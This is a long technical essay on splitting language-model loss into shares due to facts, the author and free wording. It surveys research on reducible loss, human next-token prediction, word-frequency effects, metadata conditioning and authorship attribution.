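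One of the three can be negative, though. Suppose the sentence about the bridge is in Turkish, which the model can't read. Learning the opening year would save the ideal predictor half a bit, but it wouldn't help the model, which couldn't tell that the sentence was about the bridge. The model's facts share is then smaller than the ideal predictor's, and its remainder is much larger. So some of a weak model's loss that looks like wording comes from failing to understand the context.

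### Hard cases

As in the bridge example, the loss on a wrong date belongs jointly to the facts and the author, but this changes when errors spread. If most texts about the bridge have copied the same wrong year, a predictor can learn from them that people write 1931, and the information that the bridge opened in 1932 might even make its prediction worse. Predicting text therefore requires information about what people believe as well as what is true, and in the formula those beliefs are part of A.

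Typos have little to do with facts. A writer who has spelled "definately" twice will probably do so again, so a model that predicts the correct spelling has reducible loss attributable to the author. Accidental slips of the finger are harder to predict. If a writer mistypes one word in fifty, a predictor that uses this exact rate still has 0.14 bits of uncertainty per word about whether the next word will contain a typo, plus some uncertainty about which typo it will be.

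Even the loss on a choice of wording, such as "big" or "large", can have several parts. If half of all authors write "big" 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the numbers are the same as in the earlier two-word example. A model that gives each word a 50% chance loses 1 bit. Of that, 0.119 bits come from not knowing the overall frequency of each word, which any model could learn from ordinary text. Another 0.147 bits come from not knowing which kind of author is writing, and this part is reducible only if earlier pages show the author's habit. The remaining 0.734 bits are wording entropy, which no knowledge of the world or the author can remove.

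The facts share includes random identifiers, such as access keys. A key of 32 hexadecimal digits adds 128 bits to the loss the first time it appears, about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base loses on 44 five-letter words of an ordinary web page. Telling the predictor the key would remove all 128 bits, so by the definition they belong to the facts share. Yet *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses randomly generated keys and hashes as examples of text from which a model can learn practically nothing. A large facts share therefore doesn't guarantee that a better understanding of the world would lower the loss much.

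Some identifiers only look random. A program may have computed a key from a short secret number, and anyone who had that number could reproduce the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure generator is nearly as unpredictable as true coin flips to any predictor with a feasible amount of computing power, even though its entropy in the usual sense is no more than the length of the secret number, however long the output. They define a time-bounded entropy, roughly the loss that remains for the best predictor within a given limit on computation.

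The culprit in a detective story raises the same issue, because the clues may be enough to identify the murderer, but only after a lot of reasoning. Finzi and colleagues point out that the author doesn't need to do this reasoning. She can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, whereas a predictor has to work from the clues back to the murderer. They show the difference by training models on records of chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Both orders contain the same information, but working out the position from the moves is easy and the reverse is hard. With enough compute, the models had a higher loss when the position came first.

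They also measured how the difficulty grows with the number of hidden cells, h. They gave the model a row of 32 cells, each on or off, with h of them hidden, and had it predict the row after four updates under a fixed rule. The loss eventually fell to about h bits, the uncertainty in the hidden cells, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h. Clues in fiction are rarely this hard to use, since readers solve some mysteries. If a model can't solve a mystery that readers can, some of its loss on the culprit's name is reducible.

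If the clues fit two suspects equally well, any predictor has one bit of uncertainty until the author reveals the answer. Knowing that this author never picks the obvious suspect could reduce that uncertainty, and the reduction would count toward the author's share of the loss.

### Why the loss on a word doesn't show its cause

The probabilities are known in all these examples but not in real text, so Arora and Goyal would ask humans how much of the loss on a word is entropy. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where missing facts and free wording look the same. A model asked about digit 5641 of π may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because it knows the digit but expects a different reply, such as "Sure, it's an odd number".

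The model's own uncertainty doesn't separate ignorance from real unpredictability either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive that the average entropy of a calibrated model's predictions equals its loss, so the entropy mixes the two just as the loss does.

A second answer to the same question would help show whether the model has learned the fact. Suppose two authors independently write about the bridge, and the model has one text in its context when it predicts the other. If it hasn't learned the opening year, the probability it assigns to the year in the first text rises from 50% to 82%, the chance that the two authors agree. If it has, the first text makes no difference. Johnson and colleagues compare this to an exam, where only a student who doesn't know the answer gains by copying from a neighbor.

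They prove that the gain from copying measures how far the model is from the truth, provided it is calibrated on pairs of answers. Write p for the probability that the model gives to an answer, and p′ for the probability after it has seen someone else give that answer. The variance of the true probability around the model's is then

p × (p′ − p)

For the bridge, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, and the square root is 0.4. This is exactly how far the model's 50% is from the true probability of each year, which is either 90% or 10%.

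Two authors share the year but not their errors, so this comparison detects the missing fact and treats the author's type as noise. If the same author wrote the passage twice and repeated her error, the model could predict the second year with certainty after seeing the first. Collecting pairs by different authors and pairs by the same author could therefore distinguish missing facts from missing knowledge of the author. None of the work described here has done this for ordinary prose. Johnson and colleagues tested their method on images labeled by many people, an artificial language and a navigation task.

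When a corpus has only one continuation of a context, using it twice can't replace a continuation by a second author, because the two copies always agree. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on such copies can estimate only its total uncertainty, not how much of it comes from what the model has not learned and how much from what is unpredictable.

Researchers have tried to get around this by using other models in place of people. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the reducible loss of small models in individual contexts by measuring how far their predictions diverged from those of a larger reference model. The estimate depends on the reference model and misses anything that model hasn't learned either. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) estimate the entropy of each token with a model that has an additional encoder. They report that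 language models generalized better when training brought their loss close to these estimates but not below them. This is evidence that the estimates are useful for training, but showing that they are right for any particular word would still take a second continuation.

### A resolvable floor and a subjective one

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the floor by whether more context would lower it. A prompt usually leaves out some information that affects the right output. Majumdar calls this information resolvable if it exists and someone could supply it, as with a company's codebase, a user's taste in style or a fact in a database. The rest is subjective, because it concerns matters of taste or culture that have no fixed value.

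This division is also based on bits saved. The resolvable floor is the number of bits saved by learning the resolvable information, and the subjective floor is the rest. In this theory, a larger model or more training data lowers neither floor. A search tool or a longer prompt can lower the resolvable floor, but nothing lowers the subjective floor.

Majumdar's categories don't correspond to facts, author and wording. Yesterday's score and the user's preferred spelling are both resolvable, since a prompt could contain either. Everything else counts as subjective, including a writer's arbitrary choice between "big" and "large", because the formula leaves no remainder. The formula also takes resolvable information first, so any synergy between resolvable and subjective information is counted as subjective, just as the synergy in the bridge example is assigned to the inaccurate author when the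 year comes first.

Majumdar's examples also need care because they concern whole tasks rather than tokens. Majumdar classifies computer code with a complete specification as fully verifiable, with no gap of either kind. That is true if any program that passes the tests counts as correct, but a model that predicts the code token by token still has to guess variable names. Majumdar acknowledges that the entropy of the raw text is above zero.

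A more serious problem is that, for factual questions, Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as information absent from the prompt. That puts it in the resolvable floor, which scaling can't reduce. But a larger model may be able to name the capital of Burkina Faso with nothing added to the prompt, because it learned the name in training. The loss on a recorded fact is therefore reducible and doesn't belong in the floor.

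Majumdar's own survey of benchmarks supports this objection. The floors can't be observed directly, so Majumdar checks whether the top models' scores have bunched together, and at what level. On most writing benchmarks they have bunched well below the maximum, which fits a subjective floor but could also mean that the models share a weakness or that the graders disagree. On simpler factual quizzes such as SimpleQA, the scores are high and less bunched. Majumdar infers from this that more capable models handle resolvable context better. If they do so without any extra context, those facts were never part of a floor that scaling leaves unchanged.

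## Which words better predictors predict better

Comparing the loss of better and weaker models word by word can show what the better models have learned, since any average reduction in loss was reducible loss in the weaker models. If most of the reduction came from names and dates, better models would seem to gain mainly by knowing more facts. If it came from small improvements on ordinary words, the cause could be grammar, style or better use of the context.

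### Tokens that only the larger model predicts confidently

An early comparison, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024), used LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023. It ran a 7-billion-parameter version and larger ones on Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data, and calculated the entropy of each model's prediction at each token. Entropy is near zero when a model gives almost all its probability to one token.

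Ahdritz and colleagues wanted to distinguish missing facts, such as the country after "Vänern is the largest lake in", from real unpredictability, as after "Vänern is" alone. They didn't have the true probabilities, so they used the larger model's predictions instead. If the larger model gave nearly all the probability to one next token and the smaller model didn't, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. In sample passages comparing the 7B model with a 30B one, these tokens tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms.

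This is an impression from reading the passages rather than a count, and the method favors facts. A token qualifies only if the larger model is nearly certain, and words that state facts are among the most likely to be the only possible continuation. If the larger model reduced the uncertainty about an adjective from 5 bits to 4, the adjective would still count as unpredictable. Wikipedia also has more names and dates than most text. The larger model can also be confident and wrong, so low entropy doesn't guarantee low loss. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model lacks some facts too, so some missing knowledge is counted as unpredictable.

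Most of the smaller model's uncertainty remained in the larger model. The two models' entropies were strongly correlated, so the larger model was usually uncertain where the smaller one was.

Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the 7B model's activations to tell whether the 65B model would be nearly certain of the next token. To keep the classifiers from relying on the 7B model's own entropy, they trained each one only on tokens where that entropy fell within a narrow range. Given one token the 65B model was nearly certain about and one it wasn't, the classifiers told them apart correctly more than 90% of the time. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia were right more than 80% of the time on other kinds of text, such as code. Leaving out borderline tokens made the test easier, but the results suggest that a model's activations can indicate that the next word depends on a fact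 even when the model hasn't learned the fact.

In another test, they added one of the smaller model's own guesses to the prompt as if it were the answer, then gave the prompt again. They expected the model to repeat the guess more readily where it lacked knowledge than where many continuations were possible. How readily it repeated the guess predicted the larger model's certainty better than chance, without training a classifier.

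### Names, nouns and reading times

Research on reading has measured models' loss on particular kinds of words. Psychologists use a model's loss on a word, which they call surprisal, to predict how long people will take to read it. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three older families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, and from 10 people whose eyes were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Within each family, the models with lower loss predicted the reading times less well.

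The mismatch grew most at named entities, such as real people and places. Readers spent longer on these words, and on other nouns and adjectives, than the larger models' low surprisal implied. On such words, the smallest model's average loss was typically more than 2 bits above the largest model's, a wider gap than over the text as a whole. The gap was less than 1 bit on modal verbs such as "can" and "would". Oh and Schuler suggest that the larger models draw on knowledge from far more text than any person could read.

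Some of the gain on names requires very little knowledge. Oh and Schuler's example is "Presley" after "Elvis", which a model can predict just from having seen the two words together. They also searched for the kinds of words where the mismatch with readers grew most, not those where the loss fell most, so other kinds could have improved just as much.

More recent work casts doubt on reading times as a measure of what people know. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times mostly reflect how common a word is and how often it follows the word or two before it. They compared three families of models, at many stages of training, with eye-tracking data from 470 people reading short passages and 14 people reading a novel. The more closely a model's losses tracked the frequencies of word pairs, the better those losses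 predicted reading times, with a correlation between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the model family, the data and the measure of reading time.

Earlier work had found the same peak for both in the Pythia models, after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. Michaelov and Levy's explanation is that the eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to prepare the next eye movement before it has fully combined the word with its context. A reader who knows who Elvis was may therefore still spend as long on "Presley" as its rarity would suggest.

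Models also underestimate how much readers slow down at sentences that require no special knowledge. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an experiment in which people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in a version beginning "The girl who was fed". GPT-2's loss was about 4 bits higher on these words. At the usual rate of about 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

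Timkey and colleagues tested whether models predict too short a delay because they keep more interpretations of the sentence open than people do. They used models that build explicit grammatical analyses and limited them to between 1 and 1,000 analyses at a time. A tighter limit increased the predicted delay, but the prediction remained far too short, even when they removed the correct analysis. They conclude that the human delay probably reflects extra work, such as reanalyzing the sentence, which the probability of the next word doesn't capture.

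Neither of the 2026 studies affects the comparison between small and large models, because that comparison doesn't involve readers. In Oh and Schuler's study, the larger models improved on the smaller ones more for names than for modals. But a long reading time at a name isn't good evidence that the reader lacked knowledge that the model had.

### How much common words contribute

A kind of word whose prediction improves a lot may still contribute little to the total if it is rare. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, measured how much of the loss falls on common words, using Pythia models that differ only in size. The text came from Paloma, a benchmark with many kinds of writing, and the common words were the 2,500 most frequent in FineWeb-Edu. The last two rows of the table multiply Kim's totals by the shares.

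| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss (nats) | 4.32 | 2.51 | 2.26 |
| Share from common words | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Loss from common words | 2.07 | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Loss from all other words | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Between the 160M and 1B models, the total fell by 1.81 nats, and common words accounted for 0.32 nats, about a sixth of the drop. Between the 1B and 6.9B models, it fell by 0.25 nats, and common words accounted for about 70%. The 70% figure is uncertain because the shares are rounded. Errors of one percentage point in opposite directions in the two shares could make it as low as about 50% or as high as about 90%.

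The first fall in loss looks suspiciously large. Both steps multiply the number of parameters by six or seven, but the loss fell seven times as much in the first step as in the second. All the models had the same training data, so only the size term in Hoffmann's formula changes between them. With that term's exponent of 0.34, a second fall of about 1.0 nats should follow a first of 1.81. The smallest model may be unusually bad at some of this text, so the second step is a better guide to what stronger models gain.

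Common words' share of the loss stayed at 70%, which means that the loss on common words and the loss on other words fell by the same proportion, about 10%. Common words accounted for 70% of the reduction because they started with 70% of the loss.

Kim repeated the measurement on OLMo-2, a newer family of open models. From the 1B to the 7B version, the total loss fell from 2.35 to 2.12 nats, while the common words' share of it rose from 71% to 72.5%. Common words therefore account for 57% of the gain. Here the loss fell proportionally more on all other words (about 14%) than on common words (about 8%). These figures are also approximate, since another measurement in the same paper gives totals of 2.22 and 2.00 nats for these two models.

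Kim draws a stronger conclusion, that larger models improve mainly on frequent words. This conclusion is based partly on average losses for two groups of words from a list of 333,333 words from the web. On the 2,500 most frequent words, the average loss fell by 0.46 nats between the two larger Pythia models and by 0.40 nats between the OLMo-2 models. On the 10,000 least frequent words, it fell by 0.06 and 0.08 nats.

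These averages seem to give every word in a group equal weight, however often it occurs. In the Paloma test, common words have an average loss of 3.38 nats in the largest Pythia model, above the total loss of 2.26. Common words make up roughly three quarters of ordinary text and 70% of the loss, so their average per occurrence should be slightly below the total. Giving "the" no more weight than the 2,500th most common word would explain the higher figure, because "the" is very frequent and usually easy to predict. The averages therefore can't be used to measure how much each group contributes to the total.

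The least frequent group is also too rare to matter much. A word had to appear at least 10,000 times in about a trillion words to make the list. At that rate, all 10,000 words together would make up one word in 10,000 of ordinary text. Many names and technical terms are more common than these words but not among the top 2,500, so neither average covers them.

### Frequency times improvement

A group of words contributes to the fall in total loss according to how often it occurs and how much it improves:

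contribution = share of the text × average saving per occurrence

Suppose names make up 5% of the words in a text and common words make up 75%. If a larger model saves 2 bits on each name and 0.3 bits on each common word, names contribute 0.10 bits to the average saving per word of text and common words contribute 0.225. The saving on each name is nearly seven times the saving on each common word, but names contribute less than half as much to the total. So the findings on names and on common words don't conflict.

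The total loss can fall even when predictions of rare words get worse. Kim also trained small models that differed only in vocabulary size, from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. With the largest vocabulary, the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, but the total loss fell from 3.18 to 3.14 because common words became slightly easier to predict. Making the model larger, by contrast, didn't make rare words harder to predict.

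This may help explain why DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-Base had a lower loss than V4-Pro-Base on every test text but answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Trivia questions are mostly about rare names and dates, and a modest improvement on common words could lower the overall loss even if the model predicted those names and dates much worse.

### Common words can depend on facts

Predicting a common word can take specific knowledge. In FineWeb-Edu, the 500 most frequent words make up about 58% of the text and the next 2,000 about another 16%. This second group typically includes many ordinary nouns, such as "river" and "army". After "Iceland has no standing", a model that has learned about the country's defense can give "army" a high probability. Facts can also help with pronouns. If an article refers to a scientist only by surname, the first "he" or "she" is easier to predict for a model that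 has learned who the person is.

The two ways of sorting words overlap on dates. Ahdritz and colleagues found dates among the tokens that only the larger model predicted confidently, but month names are common words. If the 6.9B model has learned that a treaty dates from March and the 1B model hasn't, Kim's method counts the lower loss on "March" as an improvement on common words.

Knowing more facts probably doesn't explain the whole gain on common words. Between the two larger Pythia models, that gain was about 0.18 nats, or 0.25 bits, averaged over all the text. If the larger model's loss were 5 bits lower on each common word that depended on a fact the smaller model lacked, such words would have to make up one word in 20 of the text to account for the entire gain. That seems too many for most writing, especially since many common words depend mainly on grammar or on the earlier text.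 A better model of the context could slightly lower the loss on thousands of pronouns and prepositions without learning any new facts.

Predicting a rare word doesn't always take factual knowledge either. The misspelling "definately" is rare, but predicting it takes knowledge of the writer. The name of an invented character is nearly unpredictable the first time it appears, and after that a model can copy it from the context. Even if models learn facts roughly in order of frequency, as one theory holds, a word's own frequency doesn't show whether a model needs to know a fact to predict it.

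### People predict worse than small models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with web text in which models predicted the next token better than people did, even though people have world knowledge and understand what a writer is trying to say. The strongest models now predict text much better than any of the models tested.

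In the first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token in passages of text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, from 2020, got 56% right on the same text, and a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they got between 26% and 32% right.

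Part of this gap comes from the unfamiliar task of guessing tokens, since players had to work out both the next word and where the tokenizer would split it. The gap became considerably smaller when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total. They couldn't tell how much of this reduction was due to the tokenizer. People might naturally guess whole words, in which case counting only those tokens overstates their ability. This also excludes many rare names, which tokenizers tend to split, and models may be better at predicting those names because they have learned how frequent they are.

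Training rewards good probabilities as well as correct first guesses. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in the second experiment 54 players compared two tokens at a time. One came next in the original text, and GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, generated the other. Players stated how likely each was to be the real one.

These comparisons are enough to estimate a probability. Write h(x) for the player's probability for token x, and y for the token that really came next. All the probabilities add up to 1, so

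Σ h(x)/h(y) = 1/h(y)

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. For example, if there were three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first came next, the ratios would be 1, 0.6 and 0.4. They add up to 2, which is 1 divided by 50%. Because asking about every token would take too long, Shlegeris and colleagues sampled alternatives from GPT-2 small and weighted each ratio to correct for how often the model would produce it.

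Players could also have used the fact that one of the two tokens came from a model. A scoring rule therefore rewarded them most for stating the tokens' relative probabilities in ordinary text, whatever they believed about the model.

The players made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated loss was higher than GPT-2 small's. Restricting the test to whole words didn't change the conclusion. But the experiment covered only 120 positions in the text and assumed that all players shared the same probabilities. Players could choose from only 11 levels between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. A player who predicts sensibly but says 99% too often will have a high loss, so part of the measured gap probably comes from poor calibration. In the opposite direction, the method underestimates the loss of any predictor that differs a lot from GPT-2 small, by up to half a bit in tests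 on models.

The results show that ordinary readers' predictions are a poor guide to the entropy of text. They don't show how well people could predict at their best, because none of the players had trained for years as professional Go players do. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people wrote more coherently than GPT-2 even though they predicted worse. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor must give suitable probabilities to all possible continuations, including those with rare names and odd formatting. Arora and Goyal's suggestion of using humans to measure entropy therefore works better if people write continuations than if they estimate probabilities.

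### Ranking the right token higher

A model can reduce its loss by moving the right token up its list of candidates, or by leaving the order alone and adjusting the probabilities. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, derived a way to separate these effects. For each rank e, they calculate p(e), the fraction of the time that the right token has that rank. They also calculate Q(e), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the right token in those cases. By definition, the loss is

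loss = −Σ p(e) log Q(e)

The Q(e) come from different contexts and don't have to add up to 1. Call their sum C and divide each by it to get q(e) = Q(e)/C, which does add up to 1. Then log Q(e) is log q(e) + log C, and the loss becomes

loss = −Σ p(e) log p(e) + Σ p(e) log p(e)/q(e) − log C

The first term is the error-entropy, which depends only on the ranks of the right tokens. It is low if the right token nearly always has the same rank, which is first for a good model. The second term, self-alignment, is the divergence between how often the right token has each rank and the model's rescaled probabilities for that rank. The third term subtracts the confidence, log C, so higher confidence lowers the loss.

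Yan and colleagues calculated all three for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, then fitted a power law in model size to each quantity. The table shows how much of the variation among the 32 models each fit accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Text | Loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
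| GitHub code | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that only the error-entropy scales, and that the loss appears to scale because the error-entropy makes up most of it in small models. The table supports a weaker claim, since the error-entropy fits only slightly better than the loss itself. Comparing model families also mixes tokenizers, and a different vocabulary changes both the loss per token and the ranks.

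The pattern has exceptions within single model families. Self-alignment follows a power law quite well in the Qwen models, with fits of 0.85 to 0.95, and so does confidence in the GPT-2 models on C4, with a fit of 0.94. On C4, the plain loss fits slightly better than the error-entropy for both Pythia and GPT-2. The strongest evidence for the error-entropy comes from GPT-2 on code, where it has a fit of 0.93 and the loss has a fit of only 0.07.

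According to Yan and colleagues, the shrinking share of error-entropy also explains why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a simple power law predicts. But a positive floor on the loss would cause the same slowdown, and error-entropy also has a floor. In the earlier two-word example with 70/30 odds, a perfect predictor ranks the right word first 70% of the time, so its error-entropy is the full entropy of 0.881 bits and the other two terms are zero. The split therefore doesn't separate reducible from irreducible loss.

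The error-entropy doesn't separate facts from style either. It can fall when a model learns the capital of Burkina Faso and ranks the right name first, or when a model detects British spelling and ranks "flavour" above "flavor".

Knowing the author can lower a model's loss without changing its error-entropy. Suppose half of all writers choose "big" over "large" 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. A model that can't tell the two groups apart always gives "big" a 75% probability, and its loss is 0.811 bits, all of it error-entropy. A model that can tell them apart and gives the right odds for each has a loss of 0.720 bits. Its error-entropy is still 0.811 bits because it still ranks "big" first every time. The saving of 0.091 bits is the confidence term, 0.095 bits, minus 0.004 bits of self-alignment.

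## What a predictor gains by modeling the author

Most text given to a language model has no reliable author label. The preceding text still contains many signs of the writer's dialect, expertise, opinions and habitual errors, and a predictor that uses them has a lower loss. Also knowing the author's name would reduce an ideal predictor's loss only a little further.

### Inferring the writer from the page

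*Steerable by Design* (2026), a study of how to control language models, writes the next-token prediction as an average over the places a text might come from, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. With authors in place of sources, the formula is

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, a) × p(a | context)

where the sum runs over all possible authors a. The first factor is what author a would write next. The second is the probability that a is the author, given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common a's texts are, multiplied by the probability that a would have written this context.

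Suppose doctors write half of all texts about heart attacks and patients write the other half. At a certain point in the text, 80% of doctors would use the term "myocardial infarction", but only 5% of patients would. A predictor that can't tell the two groups apart gives the term a probability of 42.5%, so its loss is 1.23 bits if the term appears. If the text already contains a phrase that is nine times as common among doctors, such as "presented with", the probability that the writer is a doctor rises to 90%. A predictor that uses this clue gives the term a probability of 72.5%, which reduces the loss to 0.46 bits.

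Other traits work the same way. "Lorry" makes "petrol" and "colour" more likely later. A columnist who writes "death tax" instead of "estate tax" will probably go on to argue for abolishing it. Someone who has written "should of" may well write "could of". The sum gives the ideal prediction, though a neural network doesn't have to compute it explicitly.

### A limit of log₂ M bits

Take a predictor that has learned the habits of M authors, all equally common, and doesn't know which of them wrote a document. The probability it gives the whole document is the average of the probabilities under each author:

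P(document) = Σ (1/M) × P(document | a)

Every term in the sum is positive, so the total is at least as large as the true author's term alone. Taking negative logarithms gives

loss without the name ≤ loss with the name + log₂ M

Learning the author's name therefore saves at most log₂ M bits over a document of any length. If some authors write more documents than others, the limit for each author is the base-2 logarithm of one over that author's share of documents, and the average limit across documents is at most log₂ M.

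For 100 million authors, the limit is 26.6 bits. Over a 6,000-byte essay, about a thousand words, that is 0.0044 bits per byte, less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on recent web pages. The limit matters more for short texts such as a 280-byte post, where it is 0.095 bits per byte, although a post that short may not depend on its author enough for knowing the name to save that much.

The limit also holds for a predictor that already has all the facts, so it covers the gain from recognizing that the author in the bridge example is careless. But it applies only to the author's identity and lasting habits, not to what she wants to convey in this essay, which counts as meaning.

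The 26.6-bit figure also assumes that the predictor has already learned every author's habits. If someone's writing never appeared in the training data, her name is useless to the predictor, but a description of her habits could save more than 26.6 bits. If authors vary in a hundred independent yes-or-no habits, each shared by half the population, a complete description could save up to 100 bits.

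### The cost of treating all authors alike

Modeling the author can still be important even though being given the author's name has little value, because the limit on that value applies to a predictor that already infers the author as well as possible. Suppose an essay contains 40 words that British and American writers spell differently, and the author is equally likely to be either. An ideal predictor loses 1 bit on the first of these words and nothing on the other 39, so learning the author's nationality in advance would save it only 1 bit.

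A predictor that can't represent the difference between British and American writers loses 1 bit on each of the 40 words, or 40 bits in total. That is more than the ideal predictor could save by learning which of 100 million people wrote the essay. The loss grows with the length of the text, as does the loss from every other difference between authors that the predictor ignores. All of this loss is reducible except the first bit.

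When an experiment gives a model information about the author, the reduction in loss can therefore have two sources. Some of it comes from information that wasn't yet available from the text, and the limit applies to this part. The rest comes from evidence in the text that the model didn't use.

### Labels for the source of a text

The cleanest experiment uses artificial text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. For some models, labels placed before a string identified the choices that had produced it. Since there are 32 grammars, the labels can save an ideal predictor at most 5 bits per string.

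Models trained with labels had a substantially lower loss when they also received labels at test time. Without them, their loss was about the same as that of models trained without labels, and they were worse at working out the grammar from a short opening. Given five symbols, the model trained without labels completed 81% of strings grammatically, while the model trained with all five labels completed none. Given 25 symbols, they completed 82% and 83%, respectively. A model that can often read the source from a label apparently learns less about inferring it from little evidence.

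For real text, the usual label is the web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their method, MeCo, raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's average score on ten question-answering and reasoning tests from 55.7% to 56.7%. A standard model needed 240 billion training tokens to reach the same score, compared with 160 billion for the MeCo model.

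MeCo didn't improve the loss on text without labels. Gao and colleagues report a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss in nats per token) of 13.3 with MeCo and 13.2 with standard training. Replacing each site name with a random string gave the same average test score, so the benefit came from knowing which documents shared a source. These results concern what a model learns from labels during training, not how much a label lowers the loss when it is in the model's input.

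*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the training losses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several kinds of label, counting only document tokens. Full web addresses made the loss fall visibly faster. Detailed topic labels and quality scores improved test results but had no such clear effect on the loss. The limit helps explain this for the quality scores, which ran from 25 to 50 and so could carry less than 5 bits per document.

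Fan and colleagues attribute the drop in loss from web addresses to the model copying words from the address. An address that ends in "/wiki/Metadata", for example, contains a word that the page will use many times. That word indicates the topic, so the drop in loss overstates what the model gained by learning about the author.

More direct evidence comes from news articles. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained pairs of models on the same articles, one with each article's web address, country and continent in front and one without. At 1 billion parameters, these labels lowered the loss on the article text for each of four continents, and the advantage persisted at 3 billion. Having the labels at test time seemed to matter more than having them in training.

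A country label helps predict facts as well as style, though. The answer to "When does the school year start?" differs between Australia and the United States, and journalists writing for local readers usually don't name the country. At 3 billion parameters, a model trained with labels adjusted its answer to the country in 24.1% of paired questions. A model trained without labels, but given the same country information in the prompt, did so in 21.4%. The model may have already learned both answers, with the label helping it choose between them.

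Developers have started to use labels at a larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put each document's type, language, domain and source before its text, reasoning that this makes the next token easier to predict.

### Models fitted to one person

A more specific approach is to give the model other texts by the same person. *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) reduced perplexity by 4.7% by combining general word representations with ones learned from each user. *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation* (Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2020) mixed a general model's predictions with word-sequence counts from a Reddit user's posts. This helped more than 80% of users and lowered perplexity by 5.2% on average.

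A 5.2% reduction in perplexity is about 0.08 bits per token. At that rate, knowing the author's name would save about 4 bits on a 50-token comment, which is well within the limit. Over 1,000 tokens it would save 77 bits, which is more than an ideal predictor that had learned the habits of 100 million users could gain from a name. That predictor's saving per token would have to shrink as the text revealed more about the writer.

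*Personalizing Universal Recurrent Neural Network Language Model with User Characteristic Features* (2015) reports a much larger perplexity reduction of 58.5%, or 1.27 bits per token. But the personalized model also used posts by the user's friends, while the baseline had only general background text, so much of the gain could come from having more relevant social-media text. All three studies also started from general models that were far worse at using context than current ones, so their percentages can't be applied to current models.

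Researchers have long used differences in loss to decide who wrote a text. If one author's model has a total loss 10 bits lower than another's on a text, the text is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as likely under the first model. *Artificial Sequences and Complexity Measures* describes an early version of this method, which picks the author whose known writing gives the lowest cross-entropy for the disputed text. It repeatedly attributed Machiavelli's poem *L'Asino* to Dante, probably because the poem uses the verse form of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

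Topic can mislead the method in the same way. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) checks for this by including two courses by one instructor among its 16 candidates. The neural models mixed up these two courses more often than an older word-count method did, which suggests that they responded more to the instructor and less to the subject.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, using about 643,000 tokens of that novelist's writing. They measured the models' loss on a held-out book. The model trained on the book's author always had the lowest loss, across ten repetitions with different training samples. The method also attributed the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson,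 its accepted author, rather than L. Frank Baum.

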